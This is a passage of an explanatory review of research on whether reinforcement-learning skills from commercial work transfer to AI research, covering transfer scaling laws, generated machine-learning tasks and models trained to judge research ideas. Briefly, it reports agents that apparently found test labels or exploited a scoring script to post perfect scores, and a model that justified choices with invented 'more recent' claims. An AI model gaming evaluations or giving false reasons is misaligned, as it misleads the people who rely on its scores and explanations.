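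Reed also argues that if RL generalised well, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. This argument was stronger in May 2026 than it is today, because Surge AI published its office-work experiment three months later. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose which training data improves which skills.

Patel's more technical reason for expecting every skill to need its own expert data is that a model learns nothing from RL when every attempt fails, so expert examples must first give it some chance of success. General skills could also provide part of that chance. With eight rollouts per task, raising the pass rate from 1% to 5% increases the share of tasks that give a usable training signal from about 8% to about 34%. A gain of four percentage points from commercial training would look small on a chart of test scores, but it would give later research training about four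 times as many useful tasks.

Research projects may also be too long for skills from commercial training to carry over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that models may do worse on longer stretches of text than they saw in training. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei's remark was about how much text a model handles at once, which is only part of what makes a long project hard. If Patel is right, most commercial training prepares models poorly for research projects, which can take months. The office attempt with 53 goals took only 42 tool calls.

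### Arguments that run in only one direction

Reed's essay is mainly about transfer from AI research to other work. Reed disputes the belief that once AI can do AI research, it will soon be able to do everything else, such as running a large company or designing better drones. This does not necessarily count against transfer from commercial work to research, because skills can transfer in only one direction. For example, most people who can write software can use a spreadsheet, but many people who use spreadsheets all day cannot write software.

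If models improve only at what they practise, then training makes them good at the kind of work they are trained on, whether that is office work or research.

Reed's premise about missing data applies only partly to AI research. He argues that for most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He exempts coding because the text of a program is the finished work. That exemption also covers the engineering side of AI research, but not the choice of what to study. In Transformer, however, Reed extends the argument to AI research itself.

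Other premises are much weaker when the direction is reversed. Reed argues that companies can get the data for most jobs only by deploying their models throughout the economy. They do not need to do this for AI research, which they carry out themselves, and Reed notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. He also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that nobody can simulate what buyers want, because the information does not exist until buyers choose. But a model's loss on held-out text does not depend on any buyer, and customers' wishes matter in AI research mostly when a company decides what kind of model to build.

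Reed's conclusion could even help the transfer hypothesis. If progress requires long contact with real businesses, companies will have trained their models on a great deal of commercial work before AI research is automated, so the models would already have any skills that transfer. A reader commenting on an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter similarly predicts that companies will by then have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments for every aspect of knowledge work.

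Herbie Bradley, whose views Reed draws on, warns against assuming that AI can improve inside an AI company without anything from outside. Reed also credits Bradley with the point that the tasks in the economy may change as AI takes some of them over, which makes it hard to train a model in advance for whatever comes next. The same applies to AI research. As agents take over the coding, more of the remaining work is planning and judgement, and practice on last year's mix of tasks becomes less useful.

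### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Davidson agrees with the sceptics that trained networks transfer poorly, but the optimism in the Forethought essay is about learning algorithms. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also learns from images, sound and robot controls. Similarly, a physicist cannot step in as a doctor but could have learned medicine with the same brain.

Davidson derives a strategy from this. A company would use coding and mathematics problems to develop a learning algorithm that needs little data, then test whether it also learns other digital work quickly. The suggested tests include specialised accounting software, the online game *World of Warcraft* and "byzantine government IT systems". An algorithm that could master all of these from a few examples would probably learn most jobs. Reed doubts that researchers could identify the best algorithm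 without varied real problems to test it on. Davidson would reply that the supply of checkable digital tasks is already vast.

The strategy does little for the data shortage in AI research, because Davidson expects automated AI researchers to discover the data-efficient algorithm. Companies have to build those researchers with current algorithms, which need a lot of data for each skill. Davidson accepts this, and writes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well RL generalises as companies scale it up. Until AI research is automated, then, the question is still whether skills carry over in trained networks. Human researchers could find a better algorithm first, but companies can't count on that.

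The distinction between network and algorithm does not hold in one case, because a trained network can learn from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. Davidson regards learning in the prompt as already much more data-efficient than training, although it has large weaknesses. The optimists Patel describes imagine a model whose prompt can hold six months of experience on the job. If commercial training makes a model better at learning within a session, then a way of learning transfers, even though it is stored in a trained network.

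An experimenter could test directly whether commercial training makes a model a better learner by giving two copies, one with commercial training and one without that training, ten attempts each in a single session at using a research tool new to both. If the trained copy scored higher on its first attempt, that would suggest it started with more skill, while faster improvement over the ten attempts would suggest it had become a better learner.

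### Measuring transfer as an amount of data

Test scores are an awkward way to express what transfer is worth, since five points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. In 2021 a group at OpenAI proposed measuring it in data instead. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took models that had already learned from ordinary text and trained them further on code in the Python programming language. They then asked how much additional Python a model of the same size, starting from nothing, would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

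*T* = *k* · *F*ᵅ · *N*ᵝ

*T* is the effective data transferred and *F* is the amount of Python used in the further training, both in characters. *N* is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. A model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gets

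*T* = 19,000 × 300,000⁰·¹⁸ × 40,000,000⁰·³⁸ ≈ 142 million characters

By one formula, earlier training on text helped the model as much as training on about 475 times the Python it saw. The formula is rough, since the measured curves for the same case give a figure closer to 1,000.

Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining was about ten times as valuable for Python when other programming languages made up half of the pretraining data, but they concluded that training on Python itself was much better. When Python data was plentiful, small models pretrained on text ended up worse than small models trained only on Python. The researchers also treated the closeness of two kinds of data as directional, so measuring how well training on text transfers to Python does not show how well training on Python transfers to text.

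The same idea would let researchers measure transfer by the number of research tasks it saves. Suppose a model needs 1,000 research tasks to reach some target score, and a commercially trained copy needs only 600. The commercial training then replaces 400 research tasks. At 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, eight attempts per task and $2.95 per GPU-hour, those 400 tasks would have cost about $28 million to run.

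The 2021 formula can't provide such a number, because Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, and only for models learning to predict text. They said it was unclear how far the results would extend to reinforcement learning.

Later work has kept the idea and changed the formula. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used one that also takes account of how much earlier training the model received:

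loss = (*A* · *p*⁻ᵅ + *G*) · *f*⁻ᵝ + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of target data and *E* is the loss that no training can remove. *A*, α and β are fitted separately for each kind of target data. As pretraining increases, the term with *p* shrinks towards zero, leaving *G*, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. When *G* is large, more pretraining soon stops being a substitute for target data. If the gap between office work and research were large, companies would still have to collect research data however many office tasks they added.

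Barnett's estimates of *G* ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of fictional biographies. Counterintuitively, the genome of a house cat had a smaller gap than a statistics textbook, perhaps because a genome contains little that a language model can learn. The gap is therefore an unreliable guide to how similar two kinds of work are.

Other researchers have adapted the measure. According to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), one later law estimates how much of the target data a model has in effect already learned from pretraining. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses effective data to choose the proportions of a training mixture, with the rule that data from other fields can never count for more than its actual amount. Such a formula could in principle set the proportions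 of Davidson's mixture if someone had measured the transfer between its components.

The effect of model size on transfer differs between studies. In the 2021 results, larger models transferred more. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports the reverse for models that read heart traces, where smaller pretrained models tended to save relatively more data on all six tasks. Companies would have to measure whether the next, larger generation of language models transfers more from commercial work.

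### What each answer predicts

Strong, partial and weak transfer would produce different results in the same experiment. The experiment would take the commercial copy and the coding copy from the test of the hypothesis and train both further on research tasks. In the invented numbers below, the coding copy needs 1,000 research tasks to reach a target score.

| Measurement | Strong transfer | Partial transfer | Weak transfer |
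|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial copy's research score before any research training | Far above the coding copy's | A little above it | The same or lower |
| Skills that improve on research tasks | All five, including choosing under uncertainty | Mainly planning, keeping to the goal and checking | None beyond coding |
| Research tasks the commercial copy still needs | 100 | 600 | 1,000 or more |
| Effect of doubling the commercial training | Research scores keep rising | Research scores level off | No gain |

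The strong column follows from the bet that Patel attributes to AI companies, and the weak column follows from Reed's premise about practice. Davidson's mixture fits the partial column best, because it combines general skills with spending on specialised data.

Commercial training may transfer weakly to research, or even make a model worse at it. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), much of the reported evidence that RL generalises comes from new cases of a familiar task, such as shopping on a different website. In the paper's early experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as training went on. An experiment that tested the commercial copy only on new office tasks could therefore show good results while the model was getting worse at research.

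The experiment would also need more than one starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models were trained on identical mathematics data, and their performance on many other subjects moved in opposite directions. A result from a single model might therefore be specific to that model.

Experimenters could take the research tasks from an existing set such as RSI Bench, in which Yi and Gosai ask agents to choose experiments and interpret the results. Every task comes with a problem and a score, so the set tests how well agents choose between experiments but not between projects. To test project choice, experimenters would need research ideas whose outcomes they already know but the model does not.

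## Experiments that train models on generated machine-learning tasks

If AI research tasks cost too much for people to write, companies can have models write them. Several groups tried this in 2026, mostly for machine-learning engineering, the part of AI research that involves building the most accurate model possible for a given dataset and measure of success. The website Kaggle has hosted thousands of public competitions of this kind, which provide examples to copy, and a program can score every answer.

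### How a model writes a research task

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 first to write tasks and then to solve them. GPT-5 listed 1,000 research topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables of data. Each request included the topics GPT-5 had already suggested, which discouraged repeats. For each topic, GPT-5 wrote a task description and named a dataset, and a program looked for that dataset in Hugging Face's public collection. The program found no suitable dataset for 86 topics. For the other 914, GPT-5 saw a few rows of the data and wrote starter code, a baseline solution and a scoring script.

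Many of these tasks did not work at first, so GPT-5 attempted each one as a check. If the attempt ended in an error or without a valid score, the pipeline randomly chose either to give GPT-5 the error log and ask for a repair or to have it rewrite the code from scratch. Repairing every time tended to preserve a bad design, and restarting every time threw away useful work. The pipeline discarded 359 tasks that still failed after repeated tries, which left 555.

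This check shows that a task runs and returns a number, but not that the score measures what it is described as measuring. People review this by hand for RSI Bench.

GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. The pipeline collected about 34,000 rollouts and kept the 17,000 that passed its filters, which favoured attempts that beat the baseline and excluded any longer than 32,768 tokens. Smaller models learned to imitate the rollouts that were kept. In side experiments, keeping only successful rollouts worked better than keeping all of them, and a set of complete rollouts worked better than a larger set that included truncated ones.

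Each rollout used one GPU. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, 34,000 rollouts would cost about $100,000 for each hour the average rollout ran, excluding charges for GPT-5.

### What the trained models gained

Cai and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them mainly on two existing benchmarks. MLGym has 13 tasks, ranging from image classification to writing a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents get a higher combined score on it by coming close to the best known result on many tasks. The researchers also used five tasks from MLAgentBench, which differ from MLGym's in code and scoring. The figures are averages over three test runs.

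| Model size (weights) | MLGym before | MLGym after | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

The MLGym gains are roughly 2 to 3.5 times their standard errors, so they are probably real, but the table may somewhat overstate them. When Cai and colleagues repeated the training from different random seeds, the average gain was 4.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 9.1% and 5.9% in the table.

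Much of the improvement came from producing valid solutions more often. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model produced one in 21 of its 39 MLGym runs, and the trained model did so in 38. Untrained models often got stuck repeating edits that did not help. Trained models usually escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting an answer in the wrong format. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also scored higher on five of the six tasks that the untrained one always finished, though in some cases only slightly.

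Some of the scores are suspiciously high. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of how well a classifier recognises small photographs, the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% over three runs. One run was invalid and counted as zero, so the other two must both have scored 100%. The same is true of the 14-billion-parameter model. Some photographs in the test set are mislabelled, so a classifier working only from the images should get a few answers wrong. The most likely explanation is that the agents found the test labels or a fault in the scoring script. The filter may have encouraged this by keeping rollouts that beat the baseline through cheating.

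In a third test, which is closer to the work of an AI company, the agent receives the training script of a small language model and has to find better settings. The trained models reduced the language model's prediction error by 5% compared with baselines, and typically found better settings on their first attempt. Tuning settings is part of AI research, but it is one of the easiest parts to score.

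### Making the experiments shorter

Slow experiments are a bigger obstacle for RL than for imitation, which can reuse old rollouts. On 60 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark that OpenAI built from past Kaggle competitions, one run of the code took 196 seconds on average. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that most of this time was due to the size of the datasets, which averaged about four million examples.

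The SandMLE system invents new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each, because deleting most of the data from existing competitions would have made their human leaderboards useless for judging the results. One model extracts the structure of a competition and applies it to a new subject. A second writes a program that generates artificial data from a hidden rule, adds noise, and tests a few standard methods to set the score thresholds. A third writes the scoring script, and a fourth writes the instructions.

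For example, a competition to identify animals in photographs became a task about spotting road damage from a moving vehicle. Its 147 images are computer-generated textures with cracks and potholes drawn on top. The hidden rule determines damage severity from an image's edges and contrast, and motion blur makes some minor damage look like intact road.

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,200 task ideas and ended with 912 working tasks, of which they used 848 for training. Nearly half involved images and a quarter involved tables. The average time to run the code fell to 14 seconds. Training lasted 100 updates, with four attempts at each task. If each update covered 16 tasks and every attempt ran code 20 times, the maximum, the runs would take about 510 hours, compared with about 7,000 hours at the original speed.

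Zhou and colleagues tested the models on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 competitions that they had not used as starting points. The table shows the number of competitions in which each model would have won a medal against the original human entrants. For comparison, they also trained copies on demonstrations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the 60 starting competitions.

| Model size (weights) | Untrained | Claude's demonstrations | RL on generated tasks | Demonstrations, then RL |
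|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues describe RL's advantage over demonstrations as a relative improvement of 20% to 67%, which is one or two extra medals. Luck could account for a difference that small in any one row. The gains also appeared in other settings, which is better evidence. On 62 further competitions, the trained models ranked higher against human entrants in all four comparisons, with improvements ranging from 0.2 points on a 100-point scale (37.7 to 37.9) to 9.5 points (29.1 to 38.6).

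The gains from training depended on partial credit, which gave a rollout some reward for a valid submission and more for each threshold it passed. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting and gold-medal scores, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals, the same number as without training.

Shrinking the data makes the tasks less like real AI research. With 150 examples, an agent never has to decide whether a promising idea deserves an expensive run, or notice on the second day of training that something has gone wrong. Simpler methods that suit small datasets will also often outperform large neural networks. The scores are imprecise too. On a test set of 50 images, a classifier that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Because a short program generated the labels, a model may also learn to guess the sort of rule that another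 language model would write.

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) made training three to four times faster without shrinking the data. They had a language model read each solution and predict its score, ran only about a tenth of the groups of attempts for real, and used the real scores to correct the predictions. A predictor is probably least reliable on unusual methods, which researchers most need to test. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the real runs more weight whenever the predictions became less accurate.

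Another method, from *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), makes running time part of the reward, so the model learns to write faster experiments. Given the same total time, it beat ordinary RL on MLE-bench tasks by an average of 19%, excluding the best and worst tasks.

### Larger collections and bigger gains

Later studies used stronger starting models and more realistic data, and their gains are too large to be luck. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University built 5,758 tasks from Kaggle competitions, public datasets and existing benchmarks. Models did most of the work of converting these sources into tasks and filtered out tasks with trivial answers or leaked labels. After training on demonstrations and then with RL, a 35-billion-weight model won medals in 60.6% of the MLE-Bench Lite competitions, up from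 39.4%. A different starting model improved from 34.9% to 53.0%.

In those tests, a separate search program chose which earlier solution to work on and whether to improve it, debug it or combine it with another, and the model wrote the code. The search program therefore handled much of deciding what to do next, which is one of the scarcest skills in the training data.

In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to the model. They collected demonstrations from GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, on 154 tasks that models had built from Kaggle competitions and 134 from an existing collection, and added experiments based on scientific papers. They then used RL, rewarding the model after each finished experiment instead of once at the end of a 12-hour attempt. The share of competitions in which the model won a medal rose from 37.9% to 72.7%. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only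 whole attempts, did no better than training on the demonstrations alone, so the timing of feedback seems to matter a great deal when experiments are slow.

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks by having an agent insert bugs into a working machine-learning project, which the model in training then had to find and repair. The original project is the correct answer, and the number of bugs sets the difficulty. To confirm that a bug matters, a program applies it alone to the clean project and measures the damage. Training on 200 projects raised the share of test projects that a 9-billion-weight model fully repaired from 13.6% to 72.7% for projects with one bug, and from zero to 18.2% for those with ten. The model repaired none of the projects with about fifty bugs.

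### Research ability or practice at a format

Generated tasks cover the middle of the research process. The model practises writing and debugging code, choosing among known methods, running short experiments and using the scores to decide what to change next. But each task comes with the question, data and measure of success already chosen, so the model never has to decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing or abandon a project because its question is poor. It can also raise its score without understanding why a method worked.

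BuggyMLE provides the clearest evidence that the skills can be narrow. Wu and colleagues trained a model to repair machine-learning projects, then asked it to build solutions from scratch. It did slightly better than the untrained model in some settings and slightly worse in others. The training did not reliably transfer, even though repairing and building a project involve the same libraries, datasets and measures of success, and are much more alike than office work and research.

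The same model did improve at repairing ordinary software. It fixed 33.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests, compared with 24.3% before training. So its skill at repair carried over to a new subject, but not to a different activity within the original subject. This is one small model, but if the pattern is general, commercial training should help most with the parts of research whose steps resemble those of commercial tasks. The mixture of tasks also mattered, since copies trained only on easy repairs or only on hard ones did worse on SWE-bench Lite than the untrained model.

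Du and colleagues found wider effects. In one test, an agent had to improve one component of a machine-learning method, such as the rule that a language model uses to fill in missing words, while the rest stayed fixed. Training raised the average score over 12 such tasks from 0.32 to 0.43, with gains on ten of them. In another test, the agent designed a program that directs a small, fixed language model through competition mathematics. The trained model's program reached 43.7% accuracy on problems from years it had not used during development, compared with 23.3% for the untrained model's program. Both tests are quite unlike a Kaggle competition, so the training had taught the model something more general about improving a system through experiments, although each test still provided a score to improve.

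How a model is trained seems to affect how well its skills transfer. One of the agent programs in SandMLE's tests on the 62 further competitions used a different format from the demonstrations. With that program, the 30-billion-parameter model trained on Claude's demonstrations made valid submissions in only 18% of the competitions, compared with 71% for the untrained model and 84% for the model trained by RL. Learning to copy an expert's rollouts can make a model depend on their format. RL did not have this effect here, perhaps because it rewards results however the model reaches them.

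### Whether the teacher sets a limit

In ML-AutoResearch, the teacher model, GPT-5, never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks (35%). If the filter keeps only rollouts that beat the baseline, the student model gets no training examples from those tasks, although it could probably learn the most from them.

Below that limit, a student can still do better than its teacher usually does. GPT-5 beat the baseline only some of the time on another 185 tasks, and a student trained only on the successes may learn to succeed more often. Cai and colleagues also tried a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-32B, on the same tasks. Its students improved by about 3% on average, but their scores in individual runs varied from 0.55 to 1.75, so the result is weak evidence that a less capable teacher is good enough.

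RL can make a student model better than its teacher because the reward depends on the experiment's result. Du and colleagues' model won medals in 62.1% of competitions after training on demonstrations and 72.7% after RL, matching GLM-5.3, a later version of its main teacher. In BuggyMLE, the student's teachers included two versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The student repaired 72.7% of the one-bug projects, while a later Flash model repaired 27.3%, but the student had the advantage of practice with the test's tools.

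The teacher's influence on the tasks is harder to remove. The students in ML-AutoResearch practised only on topics that GPT-5 proposed, and RL on those tasks would improve their answers to the same questions. Choosing a research question has no quick score, so a student would still depend on examples of good judgement from its teacher or from people to learn it.

### Training on other work, then testing on machine learning

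All of these experiments train on machine-learning tasks, so they do not test the hypothesis about general skills. Among published results, the first stage of Du and colleagues' training comes closest to a direct test. They trained their model on general coding and tool-use demonstrations from the Chinese company StepFun before training it on any of the machine-learning demonstrations. Its medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite rose from 37.9% to 47.0%, or about two more of the 22 competitions, which was about a quarter of the model's total improvement.

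This is encouraging for the hypothesis but far from decisive. The gain is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The demonstrations taught programming, so shared coding knowledge may explain the whole gain, and some demonstrations may have involved machine learning. The model may also have become more reliable at calling tools. Du and colleagues did not train a copy that skipped the general stage, so their results do not show whether that stage reduced the amount of machine-learning data the model needed.

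A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that trained a model on work without any programming and then tested it on AI research. Surge AI's experiments come close. Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on office tasks and tested it on tool use and software engineering, and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) added a test of the same model on command-line work. Mehta and colleagues trained on coding and tested on six software and command-line benchmarks. None of these benchmarks is dedicated to AI research.

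The missing test would be cheap, because the office-trained model and its untrained copy already exist. Running both on MLE-Bench Lite three times, with 12 GPU-hours per competition in each run, would take 1,584 GPU-hours and cost about $4,700 at $2.95 an hour. But this test would detect only a large effect. If the scores varied as much as Du and colleagues' did, the office-trained model would need to gain about 11 percentage points for the difference to be twice its standard error. Detecting a five-point gain would take about 115 competitions and $24,000. The generated collections contain far more tasks than that, so they could supply the larger test even if companies never trained on them.

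## Experiments that train models to judge research ideas

Generated machine-learning tasks do not teach a model to choose a research question. The results of that choice can take years to appear, so several groups have trained or tested models on quicker substitutes for them, taken from published papers. These studies all include ideas about AI or computer science, so they are more directly relevant to AI research than most transfer experiments, but none of them trained a model on commercial work.

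### What can stand in for a project's success

Three kinds of record have served as training signals.

| Signal | Where it comes from | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Papers and leaderboards that compare two methods | Which method scored higher on the chosen tests | Whether the tests, or the problem, matter |
| Citations | Counts for two papers of similar age and topic | How much other researchers noticed and used a paper | Good work that few people noticed |
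| Rubrics | A model's list of what a good plan for a paper's goal must contain | Whether a plan follows sound practice | Whether the plan would work, and whether the goal is worth pursuing |

All three depend on publication, so an idea that a team dropped after two days rarely appears in any of them.

Most of these studies ask a model to choose between two ideas. Models often favour whichever idea comes first, so the researchers show each pair in both orders and count an answer as right only if the model picks the better idea both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average. A model that picks the same idea in both orders, but chooses that idea at random, averages 50%. A rise from 25% to 50% can therefore come from consistency alone, while a score well above 50% requires some judgement.

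### Forecasting which method will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The winner was the method that scored higher on most benchmarks. They used only pairs tested in the same paper, because two papers may run the same test differently. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a program that searches older papers for related results. The trained system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. With the same search program but without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better.

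Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Relying on the best researcher for each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked after seeing the scores, would have given 27 right answers. The system's lead over the majority is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend choosing a project of their own. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that experts find the task hard than that the system outperforms them.

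The design guards well against contamination, because at least one method in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended and the search program returned only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Papers usually report that their own new method wins, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer one, but the system was about as accurate when the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. A language model suggested hundreds of other possible shortcuts, of which 289 could be tested. The system's average accuracy was 81.3% when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one, so surface features influence its choices but do not determine them.

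The most realistic test used 33 unpublished comparisons. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, whether or not it worked, and an AI agent had proposed about half of the ideas. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat an existing method in 21 cases (63.6%). This result is only 1.6 standard errors above 50%, but the test avoids the bias of using only published work.

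Even modest accuracy would save some effort. Suppose exactly one of two ideas works and each takes 103 hours to test. A team that chose which to test first by tossing a coin would need an average of 155 hours to find the working idea. Starting with the idea the system ranks higher would reduce that average to 141 hours if the system is 63.6% accurate, or 127 hours if it is 77% accurate.

Much smaller models can learn to forecast too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from the language-processing leaderboards on the website Papers with Code. Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. Part of the small model's gain came from answering more consistently, but consistency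 alone can't explain a score above 50%.

However, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could have learned which families of methods worked best in each period, something a real forecaster would not know in advance. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, which shared no ideas with the training set, the best version scored 67.5%. That is well above GPT-4.1 without this training but below the 77% that their own system scored.

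Good explanations proved harder to get than good forecasts. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues used RL to reward correct answers preceded by reasoning, and one version stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. Another began justifying its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A third gave coherent reasons and chose correctly on about 71% of pairs, compared with 77% for the model that gave only answers. However, the grader checked only the answer and its format, so a bad argument for the right choice received full reward. A research team would still have to judge the reasons for itself.

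### Citations and fashion

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the training signal because they exist for millions of papers. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same subfield and period. In each pair, the less-cited paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other and at most 70% as many. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and predicted which paper had more citations. RL that rewarded correct predictions raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs.

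A model may already know which older papers became famous, so Tong and colleagues also tested on pairs of papers that came out after the starting model did. Accuracy on these 194 pairs rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, a gain that memory of the papers can't explain. However, the papers had been public for less than eleven months when the researchers counted their citations, and early citations are more likely to reflect fashion than lasting value.

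Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object to measuring taste by citations because they argue that citations reflect authors' visibility, the prestige of journals and conferences, and professional networks more than the quality of research. Tong and colleagues tested part of this objection by pairing papers that shared an author, a topic and a publication quarter. In another test, they paired papers with very similar abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both tests, so the model had learned more than which authors and broad topics attract citations.

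These controls do not separate merit from appeal, because two papers by the same person on the same topic can still differ in how catchy they are. The model trained on citations also got better at predicting which paper had more attention in the news and on social media, improving from 78.1% to 86.3% accuracy. Its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers preferred rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, but that test paired some of the best-rated submissions with some of the worst. The model could have learned to recognise good research or what researchers like to talk about. The difference would matter to an AI company, since a paper can attract many citations by introducing a popular benchmark without making any model better.

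Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. The model wrote eight follow-up ideas to a recent paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models voted on which ideas would attract more citations, and the majority chose the trained model's idea over the original model's 81.5% of the time. A model taught by an untrained judge won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on the judge having learned from citations. The model may partly have learned to write abstracts that language models like. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

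### Rubrics for research plans

A rubric can score a whole research plan instead of a choice between two summaries. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had one model read each paper, describe its research goal and list 15 things that a good plan would need. A second model kept the best ten. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric required a fully automatic method and a rule for when to stop revising.

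The model being trained received the goal but not the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model graded its plans, and a plan earned credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part also met seven general standards, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The grader was no more capable than the model being trained had been at the start, but its task was easier because it had the rubric.

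Goel and colleagues checked the result with 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average rating was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original. Their answers to more specific questions were less even:

| Question | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
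| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. Research taste includes knowing which experiments to leave out, and the model seems to have got worse at this. The grader contributed to the problem. Its scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 updates, scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer showed the same improvement. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues used the version from update 100.

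Rubrics can also reward a plan for resembling the original paper. In the documentation example, one item required the method to learn by trial and error, as the paper's own method did. A plan that improved the documentation in another way would lose that point even if it worked better. The experts considered 84% of rubric items necessary for a good plan, but the rest could still push a model towards what researchers have already done.

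Contamination is a smaller worry here. The papers behind the machine-learning goals may have been in the original model's training data, but that gave the trained copy no advantage over the original. Goel and colleagues also used preprints released after the original model, and the scores improved on those too.

### Whether judgement carries over to other subjects

Three of these studies trained models in one field and tested them in others. Tong and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model only on pairs of computer science papers. The table shows its accuracy on citation pairs, in percent.

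| Test field | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.9 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Physics | 64.4 | 70.9 | 81.2 |
| Other fields | 63.9 | 71.2 | 77.4 |

Training on computer science alone produced between a third and just over half of the gain in each of the other fields. Some of what the model learned therefore applies across subjects, but examples from the field itself added a good deal. How much transfers depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5, an older model with 32 billion weights, reached 79.1% on physics after training only on computer science, almost the same as the 79.4% after training on everything.

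Transfer to biology was weaker. Even after training on all the fields in the table, the Qwen3 model's accuracy on 160 pairs of biology preprints rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%. That is nine more correct answers, which could be due to chance.

Goel and colleagues trained three copies of their model, one on research goals from machine-learning papers, one on goals from medical papers, and one on goals from preprints in eight quantitative subjects. The table gives the percentage of rubric items that each copy's plans satisfied, averaged over three leading models that graded the plans.

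| Training field | Tested on machine learning | Tested on medicine | Tested on preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
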